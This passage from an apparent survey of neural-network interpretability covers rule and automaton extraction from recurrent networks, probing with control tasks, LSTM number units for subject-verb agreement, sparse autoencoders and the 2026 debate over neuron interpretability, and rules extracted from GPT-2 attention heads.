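| Random ten-state languages (GRU) | 10 or 11, once 155 | 99.8% or more |
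| Digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | 118 | Over 99.9% |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | 441 | 100% |
| Simple email addresses | 134 | Near chance |

Each of the last three networks had classified all its training and test strings correctly, but the email network accepted "25.net" and the digit network accepted "aca11". Six states are enough for the JSON lists, but the extraction produced 441 because the network had learned something much more complicated. L\* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, so the extra states come from the network's behaviour, not from the method. With eight symbols, 441 states have 3,528 arrows, and although each arrow is an explicit rule, a reader would learn little from the list.

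Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) compared queries with clustering on 3,600 networks in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*. For one of Tomita's languages, which needs four states, queries sometimes produced automata with more than 200 states, while clustering mostly produced fewer than ten. On nested brackets, some automata from queries did worse than guessing. Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is more stable. But they judged each automaton by how closely it matched the true grammar, and this standard favours a method that leaves out the network's mistakes, which someone auditing the network would want to see.

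### Counting, nesting and transformers

Finite automata cannot recognize every language. Checking that brackets balance requires counting how many are open, and a finite automaton can count only as far as its states allow. When Weiss and colleagues ran their method on networks trained on balanced brackets, each counterexample produced an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to eight. For a network that recognized balanced brackets perfectly, the series would never end. Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that recurrent networks can learn languages that finite automata cannot recognize.

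A limit on nesting depth makes a finite automaton possible, but the automaton may still be large. With two types of bracket, it needs a state for every possible sequence of open brackets, plus one for rejected strings. That is 2,048 states for ten levels and about two million for 20. More elaborate automata help in some cases. Weiss (2021) lists extractions of weighted automata, which attach numbers to the arrows, and of automata that use a stack to keep track of nesting.

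Transformers raise a further difficulty because they have no single state vector that sums up the text so far. Their attention heads draw on vectors from every earlier position. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) adapts the query method by using the space of a transformer's internal representations in place of the recurrent state. This work concerns formal languages, and there seems to be no comparable extraction from a full-size language model as of 2026. Size alone would be an obstacle, since even a 441-state automaton would have 44 million arrows with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A language model also outputs probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings, so researchers would first have to define acceptance.

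An automaton may also be the wrong form for the description. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows how a transformer can process a nested grammar one level at a time, using its successive layers. Written as a finite automaton, the same grammar needs a number of states that grows exponentially with its depth. A model of this kind would have a short description, but extraction methods that produce only automata would miss it. (Other researchers constrain transformers during training so that they can convert them into programs.)

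### What an extracted automaton can establish

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's 1995 survey of rule extraction sorts methods into three categories by how much of the network they use. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie still use these categories in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026). Decompositional methods work from weights and activations. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit readable rules to its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. Clustering state vectors is decompositional, although it doesn't use the weights. Weiss and colleagues' method is eclectic because it builds the automaton from the network's outputs and uses state vectors to look for counterexamples.

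Pedagogical methods can show that rules match a network on the inputs tested, but not where in the network those rules are. Alsowail and colleagues fitted a decision tree to a network that classifies breast tumours, and turned the tree into 14 rules. The network was right in 94% of cases and the rules in 89%. Deleting three of the rules raised their diagnostic accuracy to 92%, but this is not evidence that the remaining rules describe the network better.

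Decompositional methods also support a claim about location, for example that one region of the state space stands for "two 0s so far". An experimenter could test this by replacing the state vector after the string 00 with one from the region for state A, then feeding in another 0. If the regions work as the automaton's states do, the network should accept, even though it has received 000. The extraction experiments described here compared answers to strings and did not try this intervention.

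Changing a single rule is even harder. Omlin and Giles used a partial automaton to set some of a network's weights before training, and the network then learned faster. After training, the automaton shows which arrow to redraw but not which weights to change. The four-neuron network uses the same 16 weights to process every 0, whichever state it is in, so adjusting them to move the arrow from C to D could also move the arrows from A and B.

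## Subject-verb agreement and whether single neurons can be read

The researchers who extracted automata usually knew which grammar to expect. Ordinary English has no such automaton for comparison, so later work has tended to look for one rule at a time, and subject-verb agreement became a standard choice. The rule is that a present-tense verb must match its subject in being singular or plural. It is harder to apply than to state, because the nearest noun may not be the subject, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". Linguists call a misleading noun like "cars" an attractor.

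To test a language model on subject-verb agreement, researchers give it the words before the verb and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms. After a singular subject, "greets" should get a higher probability than "greet". Much of the early work used the same network, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues published in 2018. It was trained only to predict the next word in about 90 million words of Wikipedia. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested it on sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network chose the right form in 78.1% of natural sentences and in 70.7% of nonsense versions, which replaced the original words with random ones of the same grammatical category.

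### Probes and control tasks

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a model's activations, while the model's weights stay fixed. Giulianelli and colleagues ran the LSTM on 1,000 sentences, saved its activations after every word, and labelled each one singular or plural according to the main verb. They trained probes on these activations and tested them on new sentences. When the network went on to choose the right verb, probes on the output of the second layer were correct 90% of the time. When it chose the wrong verb, they were correct only 62% of the time.

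They also trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at the other positions. The probe trained on the subject worked poorly on later words, but the probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked fairly well at one another's positions. The network therefore seems to store the subject's number in one form at the subject and in another at the words between subject and verb.

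An accurate probe shows that the information is available, but the network might not use it. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore used their probes to adjust the activations just after the subject. The network then predicted the right verb much more often, so at least some of the information the probes found affects its predictions.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines another weakness of probes. If the activations preserve the identity of each word, a large enough probe can memorise that "boys" is plural and "boy" is singular. The probe would then be accurate even if the model did not encode number.

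Their remedy is a second task that only memorisation can solve. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. Each occurrence of a word keeps the same random tag, whatever the sentence. A language model has no reason to encode these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

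| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer's small lead in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to read there.

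The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends control tasks, but a good control has to match the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

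### Two units that carry number to the verb

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched the same LSTM without relying on probes. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, they describe setting each unit to zero, one at a time, and testing agreement again. Two units in the second layer stood out, numbers 776 and 988. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

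| Words before the verb | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
| Mixed sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. The gates of an LSTM explain how they keep the number while other words go by. Each unit has a memory value C, which it updates after every word:

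C*ₜ* = f*ₜ* C*ₜ*₋₁ + i*ₜ* C̃*ₜ*

C̃*ₜ* is a candidate for the new value. The forget gate f*ₜ* sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate i*ₜ* sets how much of the candidate to write. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. When the network reads a singular subject, unit 988 drops its old value and writes a new one. During "near the cars", f*ₜ* stays close to 1 and i*ₜ* is mostly close to 0, so the unit copies its memory forward and the plural noun hardly affects it. Just before the verb, a third gate lets the unit output the value. The unit's outgoing weights then raise the scores of singular verbs.

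To find units that track sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues predicted the number of open phrases at each word from the activations of all units. Unit 1150, one of those that contributed most to the prediction, becomes active at the subject, stays active until the subject's verb, even when another verb comes in between, and drops right afterwards. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming weights, while its weights to their input gates are far below average. So in this small part of the network, one can read from the weights themselves that units 776 and 988 keep what they have stored while unit 1150 is active.

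In short, easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy" or "the boy probably greets the guy", removing any one unit did little harm to agreement. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that encode the number of the most recent noun and switch as soon as an attractor appears. Removing all ten hurt agreement in these sentences more than removing ten random units did. So the network has one mechanism that roughly follows the grammar and another that follows the last noun, and both add to the scores of the same verbs. Units 776 and 988 almost always hold the right number even when the network gives the wrong verb a higher score. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units cause these errors, but they did not test this.

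### Agreement in unnatural sentences

Pinker and Prince had objected that the 1986 model could learn to reverse words as easily as to copy them. Mitchell and Bowers (2020) raised a similar question about the LSTM in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*. They altered Wikipedia sentences from a random point onwards, put a marker (◊ below) at that point, and retrained the LSTM on the results. In testing, they placed the marker immediately before the verb.

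| Text after the marker | Example | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change or marker | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3% |
| Reversed | The man whose dog ◊ apples likes barks | 79.3% |
| One word repeated 23 times, then the rest | The dog ◊ bark bark … bark barks | 73.2% |
| Each word swapped for a fixed random one | The man whose dog ◊ and copy Simpson | 75.6% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. People struggle to learn artificial languages with rules based on reversal or counting, so a network's success at agreement is poor evidence that it has learned grammar as people do.

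Mitchell and Bowers then asked whether different sentences rely on the same weights. For "the dog", they subtracted the score of "bark" from the score of "barks" and calculated the gradient of this difference, which lists how much a slight increase in each weight of the two LSTM layers would change it. They compared the gradients from two sentences by their cosine. A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that a small training step on one sentence has almost no effect on the difference in the other.

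When two sentences had different verbs but the same words before them, the cosines centred on about 0.35. When the words before the verb also differed, the cosines were mostly near 0. Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the network has no general mechanism for agreement and uses different weights for different cases. But in the network trained on partly reversed text, a sentence and its reversed version had a cosine of about 0.7, so a natural sentence had more in common with its reversed version than with other natural sentences.

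They also compared sentences that need a singular verb with sentences that need a plural one. If training strengthened a general rule, training on "the dog barks" should also make "meow" more likely after "the cats", and the cosines should be negative. But more than three quarters were positive. Training on a singular verb thus tends to make singular verbs more likely in general, even after plural subjects.

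The cosines are good evidence that the network generalises little from one sentence to another, but weaker evidence about where it stores agreement. Two gradients can involve the same weights and still have a cosine of 0, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Gradients also describe only tiny changes, as Mitchell and Bowers acknowledge, whereas Lakretz and colleagues removed whole units. The network may well use units 776 and 988 in many sentences while relying on different weights, among the thousands that prepare their input, from case to case.

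### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Units as clear as 776 and 988 seemed to be exceptions. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One well-known neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it appears to have several unrelated functions.

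Superposition, the hypothesis that features overlap, became the leading explanation. Suppose two neurons, whose values can be negative, have to represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 1 | 0 |
| French text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Program code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

We read a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in its row, adding the products and replacing a negative result with 0. For French text without a plural noun, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87, and the readings are correctly 1 for French and 0 for the other two features. But neuron 1 contributes to all three features, so no short label describes it.

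This fails when features occur together. A plural noun in French text gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature is read as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a tiny network 400 features to represent with only 30 neurons, so that it would have to try something like superposition. This leaves open whether large models, which have far more neurons, do the same.

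### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, a second network might be able to separate them. A *sparse autoencoder* takes a vector of activations x and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The encoder matrix E turns the activations into a longer list f, with one number for each dictionary entry. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that belongs to one entry, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The vectors b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the following quantity, averaged over a large number of activations:

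loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ*ₖ* f*ₖ*

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity in f, which pushes most of its entries to 0, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. In the simplest version the columns of D have a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging the columns.

Take the plural noun in French text, with x = (0.5, 0.87), and let b = 0 and λ = 0.1. The table gives the loss for three possible outputs of the encoder. In the last row, the dictionary has a fourth entry that points along (0.5, 0.87):

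| Active entries | x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural 0.5, French 0.5 | (0.25, 0.44) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Plural 1, French 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Plural noun in French" 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The second row gives the correct features, but the merged entry has a lower loss because one active entry adds less to the loss than two. Training favors short descriptions of the activations, and the shortest one does not necessarily use the features that the model uses.

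Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to one of Anthropic's commercial models in *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. But the reconstructions lose information. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when a leading autoencoder's output replaces a language model's activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The lost information may include some of what an auditor would want to find.

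### Agreement circuits from features and from neurons

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used autoencoder features as the parts of circuits, arguing that neurons and attention heads are too polysemantic for that role. They also made a classifier generalise better by removing features that a person had judged irrelevant to its task.

Their agreement tests became a benchmark. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to challenge the choice of features over neurons. They compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer Meta released in 2024, using features from autoencoders that another group had already trained on it. The benchmark has four sentence templates, and each example pairs a beginning such as "The parents" with one that differs in number, such as "The parent". The quantity to explain is the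 model's score for the correct verb form ("are" after "The parents") minus its score for the other form ("is").

They built each circuit in three steps:

1. For each neuron or feature, estimate how much the change from "The parent" to "The parents" affects the verb scores through that unit alone. This uses 300 pairs of sentences.
2. Rank the units by this estimate and keep the highest.
3. On 40 new pairs, replace the activation of every other unit with its average and measure the verb scores again.

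The circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the effect that remains when only the circuit works normally. Its *completeness* is the share that remains when everything except the circuit works normally, so the ideal value is 0. Suppose the margin in favor of "are" is 5 points in the intact model and 1 point when all the units are at their averages. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the other units alone give 1.2, its completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

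Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results for neurons to two choices. The first was to use the output of the feed-forward layer, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller. The second was to estimate each unit's effect with the usual method, integrated gradients, which moves an activation gradually from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the gradients along the way. A newer method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values and needs only one gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching autoencoder features.

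The count treats a neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units, so the number of different neurons may be even lower. The model has 458,752 neurons, and a circuit of this size is a tiny fraction of them, which is strong evidence against the view that agreement is spread evenly through the network. The result is narrow, though, because the researchers found a separate circuit for each template, and a good score on all four does not establish that one set of neurons handles agreement in general. The neurons are also only part of the mechanism, since averaging them out leaves the attention heads running, and some of those heads must carry the subject's number to the position before the verb.

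### The dispute over neurons in late 2026

The agreement result concerns one behaviour, but Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader case in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Neurons in many current models multiply two weighted sums, so their values can be negative as well as positive. A neuron's positive and negative values can correspond to different things, and Cammarata counts them separately as "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

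Cammarata, one of the researchers who first presented superposition as an explanation, now thinks they misread the evidence. Their original example was a car feature in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads that combination. With ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car, but these neurons still did not mix unrelated things.

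For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains how the neuron's uses are related, but it also shows how much the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata admits this, and adds that the figure changes with how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

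Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, followed with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether a judge model could use the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, an easy comparison. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, then removed the neuron and put the simulated values in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

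A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied the effect of that vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the Gospel of John. It raises the score of "John" in both cases, though it would seem polysemantic to anyone who looked only at the texts. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

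Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. They read the outputs with the J-lens, which estimates how small changes at one layer affect what the model goes on to produce and averages this over many positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are very noisy and distort the average. The 1% figure is a share of cases, so it isn't comparable with Cammarata's share of poles. The John neuron has one clear effect and at least two conditions.

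Critics have so far concentrated on Goodfire. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and also to one shared expert. They kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the selected experts for each token, left the shared expert intact, and found that the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), counts the shared expert too and puts the share of neurons kept at about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12%.

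The group also measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if the error may rise by the same 2.9%. These are the results for four families without separate experts:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
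| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons, but the number they use still rises. Most neurons could still have one main job, a claim inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But the claim would be of limited use for explaining a prediction, because even with perfect labels there would be up to 286,000 neurons to consider for a single token. The agreement circuits are so much smaller because they explain only the difference between two scores, not why the model expects a verb there at all.

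testingthewaters (2026), another critic, questions the choice of prompts in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Interpretability researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen yet. A description that fits a neuron on familiar text may not hold in the unusual situations where it would matter most.

### When a neuron's label is a rule

A label such as "fires on mentions of the Titanic" describes when a neuron fires but not its effect, and a rule needs both. Shone and Dunlap (2026) come close to supplying both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to push a model's behaviour in some direction. On this view, a neuron adds such a vector itself whenever the right context appears. Shone and Dunlap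 selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs, and these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Even so, each neuron only contributes to a sum, whereas in the plural program the first rule whose condition holds decides the ending. A neuron may raise the score of "John", but the other active neurons also affect the scores, and a different name may still score highest. Shone and Dunlap found in their first study that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Similarly, the LSTM's number units can hold the right number while the network produces the wrong verb. Unit 988 would be accurately described as "if the subject is singular, favour singular verbs", which is weaker than the rule in a grammar.

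Experiments can still test this statement. Removing unit 988 disrupts agreement in the predicted sentences, those with a singular subject some distance from the verb, and mostly leaves the others unaffected. The LSTM has a few such units whose role in agreement can be described in a sentence, though they account for only some of its agreement. The 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account for almost all of the agreement behavior on a narrow set of templates, but the circuit scores don't show when each neuron acts or what effect it has.

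## Rules extracted from the attention heads of GPT-2

The agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B don't explain why an attention head takes the grammatical number from the subject and not from a nearer noun. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Most of these heads respond to several unrelated things, so a single rule would describe a head poorly. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and tried to write rules for when each of its features is active.

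### From attention to a sum of terms

At position *t* of a text, a head computes the vector

y*ₜ* = Σ*ᵢ* a*ₜᵢ* Vx*ᵢ*

a*ₜᵢ* = exp(Qx*ₜ* · Kx*ᵢ*) / Σ*ₘ* exp(Qx*ₜ* · Kx*ₘ*)

Here x*ᵢ* is the residual stream at position *i*, Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, and a*ₜᵢ* is the share of attention that position *t* gives to position *i*. The sums run over all positions up to *t*, and Q includes the usual scaling by 1/√d.

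A second autoencoder, trained on the residual stream, replaces each x*ᵢ* with a sum of input features, Σ*ₖ* f*ₖ*(x*ᵢ*) d*ₖ*, where d*ₖ* is the direction of feature *k* and f*ₖ*(x*ᵢ*) is its activation. Let u be the direction that reads one output feature from the head. Putting the sum into the first equation gives that feature's activation:

ReLU(y*ₜ* · u) = ReLU(Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₖ* a*ₜᵢ* f*ₖ*(x*ᵢ*) (Vd*ₖ* · u))

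The last factor, Vd*ₖ* · u, is the *value score* of feature *k*. It is positive if attending to *k* raises the output feature and negative if it lowers it. The same substitution splits up the exponent in the second equation:

Qx*ₜ* · Kx*ᵢ* ≈ Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* f*ⱼ*(x*ₜ*) f*ₖ*(x*ᵢ*) (Qd*ⱼ* · Kd*ₖ*)

The *attention score* Qd*ⱼ* · Kd*ₖ* measures how strongly feature *j* at the current position draws attention to feature *k* at an earlier one. Both scores depend only on the weights and the feature directions, so researchers can calculate them without running the model on any text.

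### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

One of the paper's examples is the rule "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English". Using made-up scores, suppose that "speaks" has an attention score of 2 with the feature for Canadian cities, and that this feature has a value score of 1 for an "English" output feature. Also suppose that every active feature has an activation of 1 and all other scores are 0.

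In "She is from Vancouver and speaks", the exponential is e² ≈ 7.4 for Vancouver and e⁰ = 1 for each of the other five words. Vancouver therefore gets 7.4/12.4 ≈ 0.60 of the attention, and the output feature's activation is 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. Without a Canadian city, it would be 0. This is a *skip-gram rule*, in which one pattern followed at any distance by another turns on the output feature.

Now suppose "Montreal" activates its own feature, with an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.5, instead of the feature for Canadian cities.

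| Text | Attention on other Canadian cities | Attention on Montreal | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is from Vancouver and speaks | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| She left Montreal for Vancouver and speaks | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.23 − 0.31 = −0.08 | 0 |
| She left Montreal for Toronto and then Vancouver and speaks | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the second text, Montreal takes most of the attention and switches the feature off. Friedman and colleagues call this an *absence rule*, because the feature is active only if Montreal is absent. The third text also contains Montreal, but the feature is still active. Before the division by the total, each other city contributes 7.4 and each Montreal contributes −10.0, so two other cities outweigh one Montreal. When the result depends on how many of each appear, they call it a *counting rule*.

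Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For this feature, those texts would all resemble the first text, so a reader would conclude that it detects a Canadian city followed by "speaks". The reader would see no reason to check Montreal, since texts that mention it activate the feature weakly or not at all.

Friedman and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2's first layer that is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", unless the address contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away.

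Another first-layer feature responds to the word "games". In four of its top examples, its activation is 0.79 where the word occurs four times, 0.63 where it occurs three times, and 0.58 and 0.51 where it occurs twice. This increase is evidence of counting, but a reader could easily miss it and just label the feature "games". Repetition can matter because "games" shares the attention with other positions. If the exponential of the attention score is 1 for each "games" and 4 for the start of the text, two mentions get 2/6 of the attention and four get 4/8. Friedman and colleagues report only a few counting rules, and "games" is simpler than a case where two patterns compete.

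### Finding the rules in GPT-2 small

Each head's autoencoder has a dictionary of 2,048 output features. For the input, the researchers used existing autoencoders with 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs of features for every head. For each output feature, they narrowed these down in two steps:

1. Take the 100 input features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of them, take the 100 features that have the highest attention scores with it. This leaves 10,000 pairs.

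They then ranked the pairs in two ways. The first multiplies the attention score by the value score and uses no text. The second estimates how much a small change in each pair's attention score would affect the output feature, averaged over a small set of training texts.

The top pairs become a list of skip-gram rules, and the feature is predicted to be active if the text matches any of them. For one first-layer feature, a single pair, "If ... then", covers most of the examples. Another feature, about cars, needs a longer list that pairs words such as "vehicle" and "truck" with "sober", "cruise" and "seat".

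To test the lists, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each head, or 14,400 in all. For each feature they collected the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts in which it was inactive, and held out half for evaluation. The appendix instead gives 150 of each and a three-way split. They measured *precision*, the share of predicted activations that were correct, and *recall*, the share of actual activations that the rules predicted. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

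About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well. Ranking the rules using training texts gave higher recall with fewer rules than ranking them by weights, but lower precision. F1 fell in the later layers, where features also needed more rules.

This test is fairly easy to pass. A random text is unlikely to contain "If ... then" or a Canadian city followed by "speaks", so a list that is too broad will rarely make a wrong prediction. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this. A list that never predicts activation also gets a precision of 1 by definition. The Montreal problem would hardly lower the score, because few random texts would mention both Montreal and another Canadian city before "speaks".

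### How common are absence rules?

To look for absence rules, the researchers took the strongest pair for each output feature and searched for a distractor, an input feature that attracts more attention than the original key feature and has a negative value score. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often they found one. The abstract reports distractors for over a quarter of first-layer features, the introduction for over a third, and the results section for the majority of features. The appendix has only a graph without printed numbers, in which the share rises in higher layers, and the researchers chose the strongest pair slightly differently there. A majority across all layers is compatible with either first-layer figure, but the paper doesn't establish which of those is right.

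The exact share may not matter much. With 24,576 input features, it isn't surprising that one often meets both conditions, even if it seldom occurs in the same text as the pattern. Friedman and colleagues therefore also looked at real texts, and found that between 5% and 25% of those that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. The output feature was less active in these texts on average. For the first layer, they inserted words that trigger the distractor into matching texts, and the average activation fell further with each extra copy. This is good evidence that distractors suppress features as the scores predict.

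### Can one of these rules be changed?

A rule such as "If ... then" can be located more precisely than anything in the 1986 network, because its two scores come directly from a head's matrices, but it is harder to state. In the first layer, most input features correspond to particular words, so the condition is readable. In later layers, the condition refers to other learned features, which need descriptions of their own. The output features also have no descriptions in words, so where the illustration has "English", a real rule has only a numbered feature.

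The rules also leave out the feed-forward layers, which contribute to the input features of every later head. Even within a head, the feature that attracts attention may not be the one with the high value score. For example, an output feature might detect that the previous word is an adjective. The head would then attend to that word because of its position, but the result would depend on the word's grammatical category.

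Nobody could delete one of these rules on its own, the way they could delete a line of a program. In GPT-2 small, a head's query and key matrices have 98,304 weights between them, and these produce all 604 million attention scores, so changing the weights to remove one score would change many others. Friedman and colleagues did not try to delete any rules. If every feature in every dictionary needed about 100 rules, there would be about 29 million rules to read, even for this small model.

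### Attention in larger models

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the same split into pairs of features to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They explain the model's behaviour on individual prompts and do not try to extract general rules. One prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In a selected 3% to 10% of the heads, they removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally". The model then predicted common names for aunts instead. This is the expected effect, and it shows that the feature helps to cause the prediction of "Sally".

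When the aunt was called Mary Sue and the text ended with "Aunt Mary", at least two pairs of features directed attention to "Sue". One matched "Mary" with the word after an earlier "Mary", and the other matched two features for names of aunts and uncles. A rule with a single pair would explain only part of that attention. Kamath and colleagues also have to search by hand for features that reduce attention, so absence rules are still easy to miss. Both projects depend on trained dictionaries, though *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a way to find query and key features without one.

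In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced heads with programs meant to predict from the text alone where each head attends. They gave a language model a summary of each head's attention on children's stories and asked it to write a Python program that would reproduce the pattern. To score a program, they compared its attention with the head's at every pair of positions, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a head divides its attention 0.7 and 0.3 between two words and the program puts all its attention on the first, the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%.

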